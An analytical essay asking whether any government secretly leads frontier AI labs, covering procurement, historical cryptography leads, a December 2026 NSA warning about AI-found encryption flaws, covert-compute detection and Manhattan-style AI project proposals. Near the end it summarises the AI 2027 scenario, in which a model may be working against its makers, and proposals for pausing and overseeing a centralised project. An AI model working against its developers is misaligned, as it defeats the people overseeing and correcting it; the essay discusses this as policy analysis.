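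The most direct evidence about who is ahead is a purchasing instruction from Trump, which gave officials 120 days to change their procedures so as to close the "capability gap" between what the public and national security staff can use. According to the instruction, the public has the better tools. It covers the workforce as a whole, so a few people in one secret office could still have something better. But it makes little sense as a cover story, because agencies have to spend money and effort carrying it out.

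A government can buy a frontier model and still use it badly. In September, an official told the news site DefenseScoop anonymously that they pay for Claude at home and get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. That is one person's guess about their own productivity. The official's complaint was about missing features, not weak models. GenAI.mil gave users no way to connect the models to other programs, build agents or let the AI into an inbox. The chips missing from the CIA's and NSA's secret networks in May caused a similar problem.

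It is less clear whether the memorandum's computing plan is meant for running purchased models or training new ones. Officials had 90 days to draw up a roadmap that should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale," if Congress provides the money. Running purchased models is the more natural reading, but the same chips can train models, and a site big enough to serve every intelligence agency could train a fairly large one. The size of these facilities, once somebody can estimate it, will be better evidence of the government's intentions than the memorandum's wording.

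The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, due by early September, "to address sensitive national security issues." The Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024, which this one replaced, had a classified annex too, so the annex isn't a sign of anything new. Still, nobody outside can refute someone who cites it as evidence of a secret program.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees Trump's national security AI memo as the work of a government that cannot "outbuild the frontier" and so tries to manage the companies that can. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he describes the United States as a customer for technology that it did not design and "cannot replicate." Nguyen led AI adoption across agencies and would probably have heard about a large in-house effort. A former official who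 knew of one would have to keep it secret, but secrecy wouldn't require him to say that the government can't do the work.

### What they build themselves

The armed services have built some chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in 2024 for unclassified work, and the Army made CamoGPT. Military programmers and their contractors wrote the interface, security controls and document search, but they used existing language models instead of training one from scratch. These systems were useful partly because they arrived before the Pentagon had approved commercial products for everyone. They were less capable than frontier models from the start, and the Air Force retired NIPRGPT when GenAI.mil became available.

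An agency can go further by training an existing model on its own secret documents, and German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing this. But intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments so that no one person can betray them all, and a model trained on everything could reveal an agent's name to anyone who asked the right question. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, says that compartmentalization then "goes out the window." Raymond runs a company that sells the alternative, a model that only looks documents up. An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, at much greater cost, or let only a handful of people use a model trained on everything.

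A model tuned in this way might be the best in the world at reading one foreign navy's radio traffic. But it would get most of its general ability from the company that trained the original model, and would fall behind when that company released its next one.

The Genesis Mission has the most ambitious public goals of any American government program that trains models. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge of connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that researchers can train "scientific foundation models". These models learn from data such as measurements and simulations, and researchers may well train some of them from scratch. The June memorandum extends the program to national security missions, again with private partners. Most of this work doesn't compete with frontier models, since a Genesis model could predict the behavior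 of a new alloy better than any OpenAI model and still be useless for writing software.

The best-known language model that a spy agency has trained for itself is Israeli. The Guardian, together with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had trained a model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the unit had begun to use it. The unit had a practical reason to build its own, because commercial models learn mostly from written Arabic on the internet, while people on the phone speak in dialect.

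It isn't clear whether Unit 8200 trained its model from scratch or built on an open one, and there are no public test results. Given how much compute the leading labs use, its model is almost certainly far behind theirs at general work. But it may well be better than any of their models at following a phone call between two people in Gaza, because secret data can give an agency a narrow lead without a leading lab's budget.

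Britain and France mostly buy rather than build. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses Palantir's software and in 2025 ordered a secure cloud from Google for £400 million. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company, to run its models on machines under French control. Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones, but the US government could not cut off France's access to Mistral's models as easily as it cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos in June.

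## Could a secret government program already be ahead?

An intelligence agency with a better model than any company's could keep it secret while still buying commercial ones. Agencies have kept similar secrets before. In cryptography, government mathematicians got years ahead of academics at least twice, and the public found out decades later.

### The leads that agencies have hidden

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote a report arguing that this was unnecessary. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the idea to a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could drown it out with noise. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver would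 know what the noise was and could subtract it.

Ellis couldn't find mathematics that did the same for coded messages, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found it in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encode a message, but decoding it requires the two primes, which nobody else can work out in a reasonable time. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. *Early-70's PKC papers available online* (Gutmann, 1998) dates Williamson's reports to 1974 and 1976.

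GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced the equivalent of Cocks's, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ revealed that it had been first only in December 1997, when it released the first of six papers its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an American government profile of Diffie, also tells the British side of the story.

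GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea, four on RSA and two on the other method. It kept its work secret for 20 more years after public researchers had caught up.

The second lead lasted longer and was more useful. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through each round of scrambling. If the pattern is too regular, the attacker can work out part of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, published the technique in 1990 and found that DES, the US government's standard cipher since 1977, resisted it strangely well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that IBM's team had known about the technique by 1974 and had built DES to withstand it. The NSA knew about it too, and IBM agreed to keep it secret because it would work against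 many other ciphers.

That was a lead of at least 16 years, and a private company also knew the secret. It is a good precedent for anyone who suspects that today's labs and the NSA are withholding knowledge from the public.

Governments have hidden large projects as well as clever ideas. From 1961 to 1992, the United States concealed the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for seven years before publicly acknowledging the plane.

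### Who found the flaws behind the December 2026 warning?

In early December 2026, it looked as if something similar might be happening. On December 2 the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes that should withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was recent discoveries that affect codes now in use, but it didn't name the codes or the discoverers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance listed several methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The guidance didn't state that anyone had broken these methods, but the price of Bitcoin plunged.

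Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum codes themselves, and many people, even specialists, assumed that the NSA was referring to it. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning concerned something else, which was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

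In a joint statement with two other agencies on December 2, the NSA credited "American SI companies" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they were the companies. Researchers at each had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times had reported this two days earlier.

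According to every account from people in a position to know, two companies made the discovery using internal models. Those accounts aren't independent of each other. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and how the White House promoted their statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence. But it is hard to see what a spy agency would gain by crediting its own discovery to two companies, one of which its parent department has blacklisted. The companies are also acting as if the problem is real, since they now plan to move their own systems to the new codes by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

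The two companies have restricted access to the findings since the discovery and won't publish their methods or the exact dates. For now, the US government, its British partner and two labs know something about the world's encryption that no one else does. This fits the suspicion that the government has secret AI results, but it got them from companies.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, proposes that the NSA had known about the weakness for at least 11 years. Wang thinks the weakness concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects a large share of internet traffic. In this kind of cryptography, someone starts at a known point on a curve and takes a secret number of steps by a fixed rule. Its security depends on how hard it is for an attacker who sees only the start and the finish to work out the number of steps.

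Wang's evidence is a set of odd NSA decisions. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256, the smaller of its two approved curves, and kept the larger, P-384. It also advised suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Its December 2026 guidance still accepts the 2015 list as a stopgap. Wang asks how the NSA could be confident that nobody would soon extend the attack to P-384 if the attack had surprised the agency a few weeks earlier.

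Mathematicians noticed the 2015 changes at the time. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) considered whether the NSA could break elliptic curves and doubted it. Journalists and experts who had seen the files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had reported no evidence that the agency was ahead of outsiders on this problem or on factoring. The NSA had also promoted elliptic curves for two decades, which would have been reckless if it knew they were weak, because an adversary might find the weakness too.

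These are good arguments against the NSA having known in the 1990s, but they are much weaker against Wang's version. Snowden leaked his files in 2013, so they couldn't reveal a discovery made in 2014, and the NSA stopped promoting elliptic curves in 2015. Outsiders' failure to find an attack is also weaker evidence if two AI models have now found one. According to Wang, Menezes now has the same suspicion.

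Some of this may have a more ordinary explanation. Koblitz and Menezes describe how the NSA had always wanted the larger curve for Top Secret material and the smaller one only for Secret, so in 2015 it may simply have adopted the stricter standard for everything. That doesn't explain why it also readmitted a size of RSA that is only about as strong as the curve it dropped. Whitehouse called the discovery new, and no official has named elliptic curves as the problem. Wang's theory is plausible but far from established.

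If Wang is right, the NSA had a long lead in code-breaking, a specialty separate from AI, until two companies' general-purpose models closed it. The agency's 2015 knowledge couldn't have come from a secret frontier model, because nobody had anything like one then. Whether or not Wang is right, the December reports show the labs' AI catching up with or passing government mathematicians, and they aren't evidence that the government has better AI.

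### Why AI is a poor candidate for the same kind of lead

Cocks reportedly worked out his method in one evening at home, where he wasn't allowed to write it down. He needed no equipment. GCHQ paid only a few salaries to get its lead, and few people had to keep the secret. It also had little competition, since most professional cryptographers in Britain and the United States worked for the state, and hardly anyone apart from banks wanted to buy encryption.

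A secret program would have almost none of these advantages in frontier AI. The main input is computing power that costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Most of the people who know how to use it work for companies. Demand is so large that investors pay for the research in advance, so an agency would be competing with several rivals, each richer than it is.

The condition about small teams is less clear. Labs employ thousands of people, but a few people can still have an idea that changes the field. Eight people, most of them at Google, wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An agency might have found a training method that gets ten times as much out of each chip, which would let 120,000 chips do the work of the 1.2 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

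The best technical argument for a secret lead is that a government agency has found a much better method, and this can't be ruled out. But the labs also have secret methods, and the agency's would have to be ten times better than those, not just better than published ones. The agency would also have to find it with far fewer experiments. Testing an idea takes a lot of computing, unlike checking a mathematical proof, because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones.

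The history of the microchip is a closer match. Companies invented the integrated circuit, but the American military and the space program were the first to buy it in quantity, for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. According to John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, the military bought all of the $4 million worth of integrated circuits that American firms sold in 1962, at an average of $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33, the market had grown to $312 million, and the military's share had dropped to 37 percent.

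The military's spending on these chips grew about 29-fold in those six years, but it lost its position because everyone else's spending grew faster. Chipmakers then designed their best products for computers and calculators, which sold in far larger numbers than missiles. Meanwhile, weapons that took a decade to develop went into service with old parts. In 1980 the Pentagon began VHSIC, a program costing about $1 billion, to catch up with commercial chips. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to use commercial standards wherever they could.

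The military was not the main early customer for frontier language models. Their first large markets were office workers, programmers and the general public, and the Pentagon's $200 million contracts came later. The government got the best electronics first in the 1960s, but AI started out with a mainly commercial market, as microchips had by the 1970s.

### How visible would a frontier program be?

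Even if a government paid whatever it cost to build a program as big as Anthropic's was at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips, it would still have to hide the program from journalists, foreign intelligence services, and most of its own officials.

A secret program would need a supply of AI chips, which can be partly traced from public sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's data on this. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but had found the buildings that house only about 3 million (15 percent).

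That leaves 4.5 million chips with no known owner, so public data can't rule out a secret lab, but suppliers would have private records of a large order. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced AI chips, and a handful of firms supply the memory and assemble the servers. A secret order for a million chips would involve people at several of these firms, in several countries, while other customers were complaining about shortages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that suppliers of other specialized data center parts would have records too.

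A secret program would also need a large supply of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 1.2 million of them would draw nearly 1.6 gigawatts, more than a typical reactor at a nuclear power station produces. Chips become about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, but the largest data centers have been doubling in size every seven months, so a program that kept up with the frontier would need more power each year. Utilities plan for loads this large years ahead. A site that generated all its own power wouldn't appear in grid records, but the largest naval reactors produce only up to a few hundred megawatts, according to the same paper, so one could run 100,000 H100s but not a program the size of Anthropic's.

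Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The equipment that removes it distinguishes a data center from a warehouse in satellite photographs, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and infrared images can help confirm the identification. At a gigawatt, the cooling equipment is enormous, and only a few places in the world have anything like it.

Satellite searches work badly for data centers as small as 10 megawatts. In a 2023 estimate that both papers use, Pilz and Heim put the number of data centers above that size at between 335 and 1,325, with 70 percent confidence. The estimate covers only buildings that somebody had labeled as data centers. An analyst looking for one secret site would have to distinguish it from hundreds of ordinary ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the data centers of interest get smaller.

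The NSA held a groundbreaking ceremony for its best-known data center, in Utah, in January 2011, and reporters soon learned that it would draw 65 megawatts. That is enough power for about 50,000 H100s, or 4 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A frontier program would need the equivalent of more than 20 of these sites, and nobody has found any.

Satellite images can't show who is using a building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that the tools states can use from a distance are good at spotting large infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments, but poor at detecting what software is running or overcoming determined concealment. A program on machines that an agency rents in a known commercial data center would be the hardest to spot from outside, so evidence of it would have to come from people.

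To get ahead, a secret program would have to draw several hundred researchers from a small number of companies, where their colleagues know what they are good at and would wonder where they had gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as whistleblowers, leaks and spies, as highly feasible to use. A secret program will probably become easier to hide as models do more of the research themselves, because an agency that held the weights of a good commercial model could use it for work that once required people from the labs.

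### How likely is detection, and how soon?

The published figures cover how many chips and buildings searchers can identify. Using them to estimate the chance of detecting one hidden site requires assumptions about how well each method works and whether the methods fail in the same cases.

*How to Catch a GPU* notes that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, power records, suppliers and human sources each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a gigawatt site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent, so the site has an 87 percent chance of being exposed within one year and a 98 percent chance within two. For a small site, each method might have only a 10 percent chance, and the chance of exposure within a year would be 34 percent. Real methods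 aren't fully independent, because a good cover story can fool several at once, so the real totals would be lower for the same individual chances.

Secret nuclear sites give a sense of how long a covert program can go undetected. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, and foreign intelligence services identified it only in 2007. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, roughly two years after work began. Both countries were under close watch. A frontier AI program ought to come to light faster because, unlike those sites, it would need a gigawatt of power and a million parts from one factory. But even a two-year delay would be serious, since that is enough time to train several generations of models.

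The delay is less of a problem for judging whether a secret program is ahead now. A program that leads the frontier in late 2026 would also have needed large amounts of computing for experiments in 2024 and 2025. It would have had to go unnoticed that whole time while growing as fast as OpenAI did.

### The secret budget

Money is easier to hide than a power station, and Congress routinely approves classified spending. But the US government publishes its total spending on intelligence. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration requested $115.5 billion, with $81.9 billion for national intelligence and $33.6 billion for military intelligence. This has to pay for satellites, code-breaking, spying and staff salaries.

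The request doesn't include a figure for the NSA, but a budget that Snowden leaked in 2013 listed $10.8 billion for the agency, out of $52.6 billion for national intelligence. If the NSA's share hasn't changed, it now gets about $17 billion.

| Item | Billions of dollars | As a share of the intelligence request |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence request, fiscal 2026 | 115.5 | 100% |
| OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 | 50 | 43% |
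| The same without serving customers (about half) | 25 | 22% |
| NSA budget, if its 2013 share still holds | 17 | 15% |
| Nvidia's sales, year to January 2026 | 216 | 187% |

A secret program with no customers to serve would need about $25 billion a year, before salaries, to match OpenAI's research computing. That is more than a fifth of the intelligence budget and probably more than the NSA's entire budget. Intelligence agencies couldn't have found the money by trimming other programs. Newspapers reported within weeks on a much smaller sum, the White House's $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI.

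The Pentagon also has secret weapons programs that the intelligence total doesn't cover. Its budget is close to $1 trillion, so it could find $25 billion if the president and a few senior members of Congress agreed. This calculation therefore suggests that a secret frontier program is unlikely but not impossible.

The comparison with Nvidia is stronger evidence against the theory. In the 1960s the military was the chip industry's main customer, but now Nvidia alone sells almost twice as much in a year as the United States spends on intelligence. If the secret program spent its $25 billion on Nvidia chips, it would account for more than a tenth of the company's sales, and American accounting rules require companies to report any customer that large. They don't have to name the customer, and an order placed through intermediaries might not show up as one buyer, but investors study those disclosures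 closely.

Together, these checks make it very unlikely that any government has secretly trained a better general-purpose model than the leading labs have. Each check has gaps, but a secret program would have to evade all of them at the same time, for years.

### A narrow lead is much easier to hide

The points above apply only to a general lead, meaning a model that is better than the labs' best at most things. An agency could still gain a narrow lead at one task, such as breaking a type of code or picking targets from radar images, by training a commercial model further on secret data.

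Specialized training takes a tiny fraction of the resources. Five thousand H100s would be plenty for a lot of it, and they would draw about 6.5 megawatts. Satellite searches already struggle to find sites larger than that. The staff could fit in one corridor, and the cost would be hard to notice in the NSA's budget. All four conditions that helped GCHQ in 1973 hold again, or nearly do: the team is small, the extra inputs are cheap, the state employs most of the people who do this work, and there is no legal market for the product.

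The December discoveries show how a government might gain such a lead without secretly training its own model. Both companies now plan stronger safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop attacks on widely used codes. An agency with a copy that lacked those safeguards could use it to develop such attacks and keep the results secret. It would then be ahead of the public in code-breaking.

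How long a narrow lead lasts depends on its source. Wang believes that AI models can now reproduce any mathematical result that humans have found, and that "there are no maths secrets anymore." This is probably too strong, but mathematical secrets are getting harder to keep. If two labs separately found weaknesses within months, a third will probably find them too, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs." A lead based on secret data lasts longer, because a model can't work out what a submarine sounded like without access to the recording.

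Outsiders have few ways to detect narrow leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programs and records of each chip's owners could still work when the computing is spread over fairly small clusters. Chip records would show that an agency has 5,000 chips but not what it trained on them. The government very likely does have secret AI tools for narrow tasks.

### Signs that the answer is changing

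In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses to a discovery he and a colleague had made about uranium. He found none. American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and the field's leading researchers no longer appeared in them. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because somebody was building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too. He was right about the secrecy, although Soviet spies in Britain had already sent Moscow better evidence.

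Flerov could infer a secret program from the silence because physicists normally published everything. AI labs now say little about how they train their models, for commercial reasons, so their silence on that subject isn't evidence of a secret program. Silence about things they usually publicize would be stronger evidence, and there has already been some. Labs have spent much of 2026 announcing mathematical results, and VandeHei reported that the administration had asked them to pause work that might help to break encryption. In December two of them withheld their methods after consulting the government. So far the secrecy covers particular results, and the companies themselves announced it.

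If the training of frontier models began to move from companies to the government, other signs should appear too. Well-known researchers would leave the labs without naming a new employer and stop publishing. The share of AI chips with no known owner, now 22 percent, would rise instead of shrinking as tracing improves. A gigawatt data center might be built on federal land with no company as its tenant, or the intelligence budget request might jump by tens of billions of dollars in one year. A leading lab might keep receiving chips but release nothing for a year while its competitors continued to release models.

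The earliest sign that a secret government program was ahead would probably be a change in what the agencies seek from commercial labs. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all the models. If the agency stopped asking the labs for early access, it might have something better of its own.

A narrow lead would show up differently, if at all. An agency that knows about a weakness has to protect its own side, so it may change its advice without saying why. In the 1970s, IBM's designers strengthened the DES cipher against an attack that almost nobody else knew about. Outsiders noticed odd choices in the design, and many wrongly suspected that the NSA had made the cipher easier to break.

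## What would a Manhattan-style AI project look like, and how likely is one?

Nearly everyone who proposes an American state project for AI assumes that companies are ahead of the government. Their proposals describe how the state might take over or join the companies' work. Most refer to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but they borrow different parts of it.

### The original

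The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves of its Corps of Engineers in charge. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent of the cost. Over 80 percent went to Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Hanford, in Washington State, which produced the uranium and plutonium.

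In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants, but companies ran them. DuPont built and operated Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Army built secret towns, guarded them and hunted for spies. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes this role and urges the Army to do something similar again.

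General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided up the work so that most employees didn't know what they were making. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Soviet intelligence knew much more than Truman because it had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

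In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of the American economy. The same share today would be around $125 billion, roughly an eighth of what companies spend each year on AI data centers and equipment. Only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, but investors are already funding AI, so a state project would have to take over an existing industry or compete with it. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments have therefore lost the chance to monopolize AI as they once monopolized the bomb.

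### What the proposals would do

A government could nationalize the labs, start its own project or partner with companies, the three routes listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Most of the detailed plans are for partnerships.

The best-known forecast of a Manhattan-style AI project is "IV. The Project" in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner assumes that AI will keep improving until it can match people at all mental work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that it will soon afterward become superintelligent, or far smarter than any person. He also assumes that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon, so a lead of a few months could matter in a war.

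He expects the US government to react as it did to Covid, by ignoring the danger until it is close and then responding on a huge scale. The trigger might be a model that hacks critical systems or helps a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would begin asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

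Aschenbrenner allows for nationalization but thinks an arrangement short of that is more likely. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Congress would know about the project and fund it. Companies could sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period had passed. He points out that the Manhattan Project also started late. Einstein warned Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

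In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation. All 12 members approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), but the measures it proposed were much more modest than the program's name suggests. Agencies would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation didn't call for taking over a lab, moving its researchers or making their work secret. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy.

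*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines the practical problems. Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's security lead said repairs would take at least six months, leaving a $2 billion facility idle. The Harrises also conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Some thefts are documented, such as a Google engineer passing trade secrets to Chinese firms, but the broader claim depends heavily on anonymous interviews, and the published report has long redactions.

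In their plan, the Energy Department would supervise the project. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run it day to day, so the labs would do the research. Vetted staff would work in new data centers far from cities. Investors would keep funding better models in exchange for profits from any that the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. The project would also try to disrupt Chinese AI programs from the start. Everyone they interviewed agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal it, so the plan doesn't depend on hiding its existence.

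AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a government that gradually becomes more involved in AI development. The Pentagon begins contracting with a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, in late 2026. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but holds off, partly for fear of slowing it down. That fall, a leak reveals that a newer model may be working against its makers, and government officials join a committee overseeing the company. In one of the two endings, the president then uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain most of its rivals' computing power.

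Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the government already directly controls a single AGI project, which is where the other plans end. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable and asks how to make it less dangerous. She proposes that any technician who fears a training run is becoming dangerous could stop it through one duty officer, much as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve by supermajority each major step, including starting a training run, using the model internally and giving it access to new systems.

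| Plan | Who would own the labs | Where the work would happen | What would be secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Probably their shareholders, through a merger or joint venture | A secure site for the core team; data centers in the United States | Research and weights, but not the project's existence |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Their present owners | Not specified | Not specified |
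| Harris and Harris | Private investors, under Energy Department supervision | New, remote data centers | Weights, research and operations against rivals |
| AI 2027 | Private owners, with officials sharing oversight | The company's own data centers | The newest models, for months |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Left open; the government would have direct control | Data centers cut off from outside networks | Most technical work, with channels to the board and president |

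Only the last of these comes close to the control the Army had over the bomb project, and none would hide the whole effort from Congress. Someone who predicts "a Manhattan Project for AI" could therefore mean anything from a large set of contracts to a government takeover.

### Would the state have to take over?

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone would require a government project. Labs can't vet and monitor staff as an intelligence agency can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research finding that a company may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

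That is a good argument for government help, but it doesn't show that the government must control the research. Harris and Harris estimate, for example, that defending against the $20,000 attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and they recommend many such measures even if no national project begins. Putting the best researchers and models in one place would also make that place the obvious target. Los Alamos had guards, fences and censored mail, but Fuchs still got the bomb's design to Moscow.

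The military argument for a Manhattan-style project depends on how much has to be added to a general-purpose model before it becomes a weapon. The United States didn't need a secret national project to control electricity, steel or computers, even though its military depends on them. It let companies make them and kept the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber or a submarine. AI could work the same way. A commercial model might help to choose targets only after the military connects it to classified intelligence, and the military can protect that intelligence without owning the model's developer.

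Anthropic's Mythos Preview is evidence against this reply. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws came with the general model, so anyone who stole the weights would have gained most of that ability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have also found weaknesses in widely used cryptographic codes. Aschenbrenner's comparison with a weapon is therefore fairly good for hacking and code-breaking. But the comparison with electricity is better for most other military work, such as logistics or reading intercepted messages, because the model is of limited use without the military's own data and equipment.

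Rivalry with China gives the government a reason to pool the labs' resources. At the end of 2025, a merger of the five leading labs would have had about 3.6 times the computing power of OpenAI, the largest user. Computing for frontier models has recently grown fivefold a year, so the merger would have provided about ten months' growth at once. That would be a real advantage, but the country could gain it only once, and researchers would spend part of those months moving and learning to work together.

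Pooling could slow research down, too. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, and that under nationalization officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. The labs have been overtaking each other every few months, which supports his argument to some extent. But a state project can also try several approaches. Groves wasn't sure how best to make material for a bomb, so he paid for several methods of enriching uranium as well as for plutonium. Thierer also treats small equity stakes and state ownership as forms of the same mistake, but a government with a few percent of each lab's shares would have little power to stop them competing.

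The Second World War offers another model. Roosevelt's administration got tanks and planes by partnering with the owners of Detroit's factories rather than nationalizing the factories, as *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* points out. The commission's plan is closer to this than to the Manhattan Project, because it would leave the companies in place and give them government contracts.

Other countries would react to an American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that they may fear a state with its own project would use advanced AI against them. It favors a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, and predicts that such a partnership would protect its work better than a company could, though not as well as a single government. Harris and Harris accept that a national project would lead China to accelerate its own, but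 reply that China is already racing about as hard as it can.

### Who should be in command?

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, no chief executive should command it. He says the government has courts, elections and a military tradition of refusing illegal orders, while the special governance structures that labs invented "collapsed the first time they were tested". A single project would also make caution easier. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could adopt one set of rules for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it, although China still might.

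*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) accepts part of the nuclear comparison. The heads of AI companies make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But a launch does its damage directly, whereas an AI model is released for the public to use and improve, and does harm later, when some of its many users misuse it. A chain of command designed for a few launch decisions would be poorly suited to dealing with that misuse.

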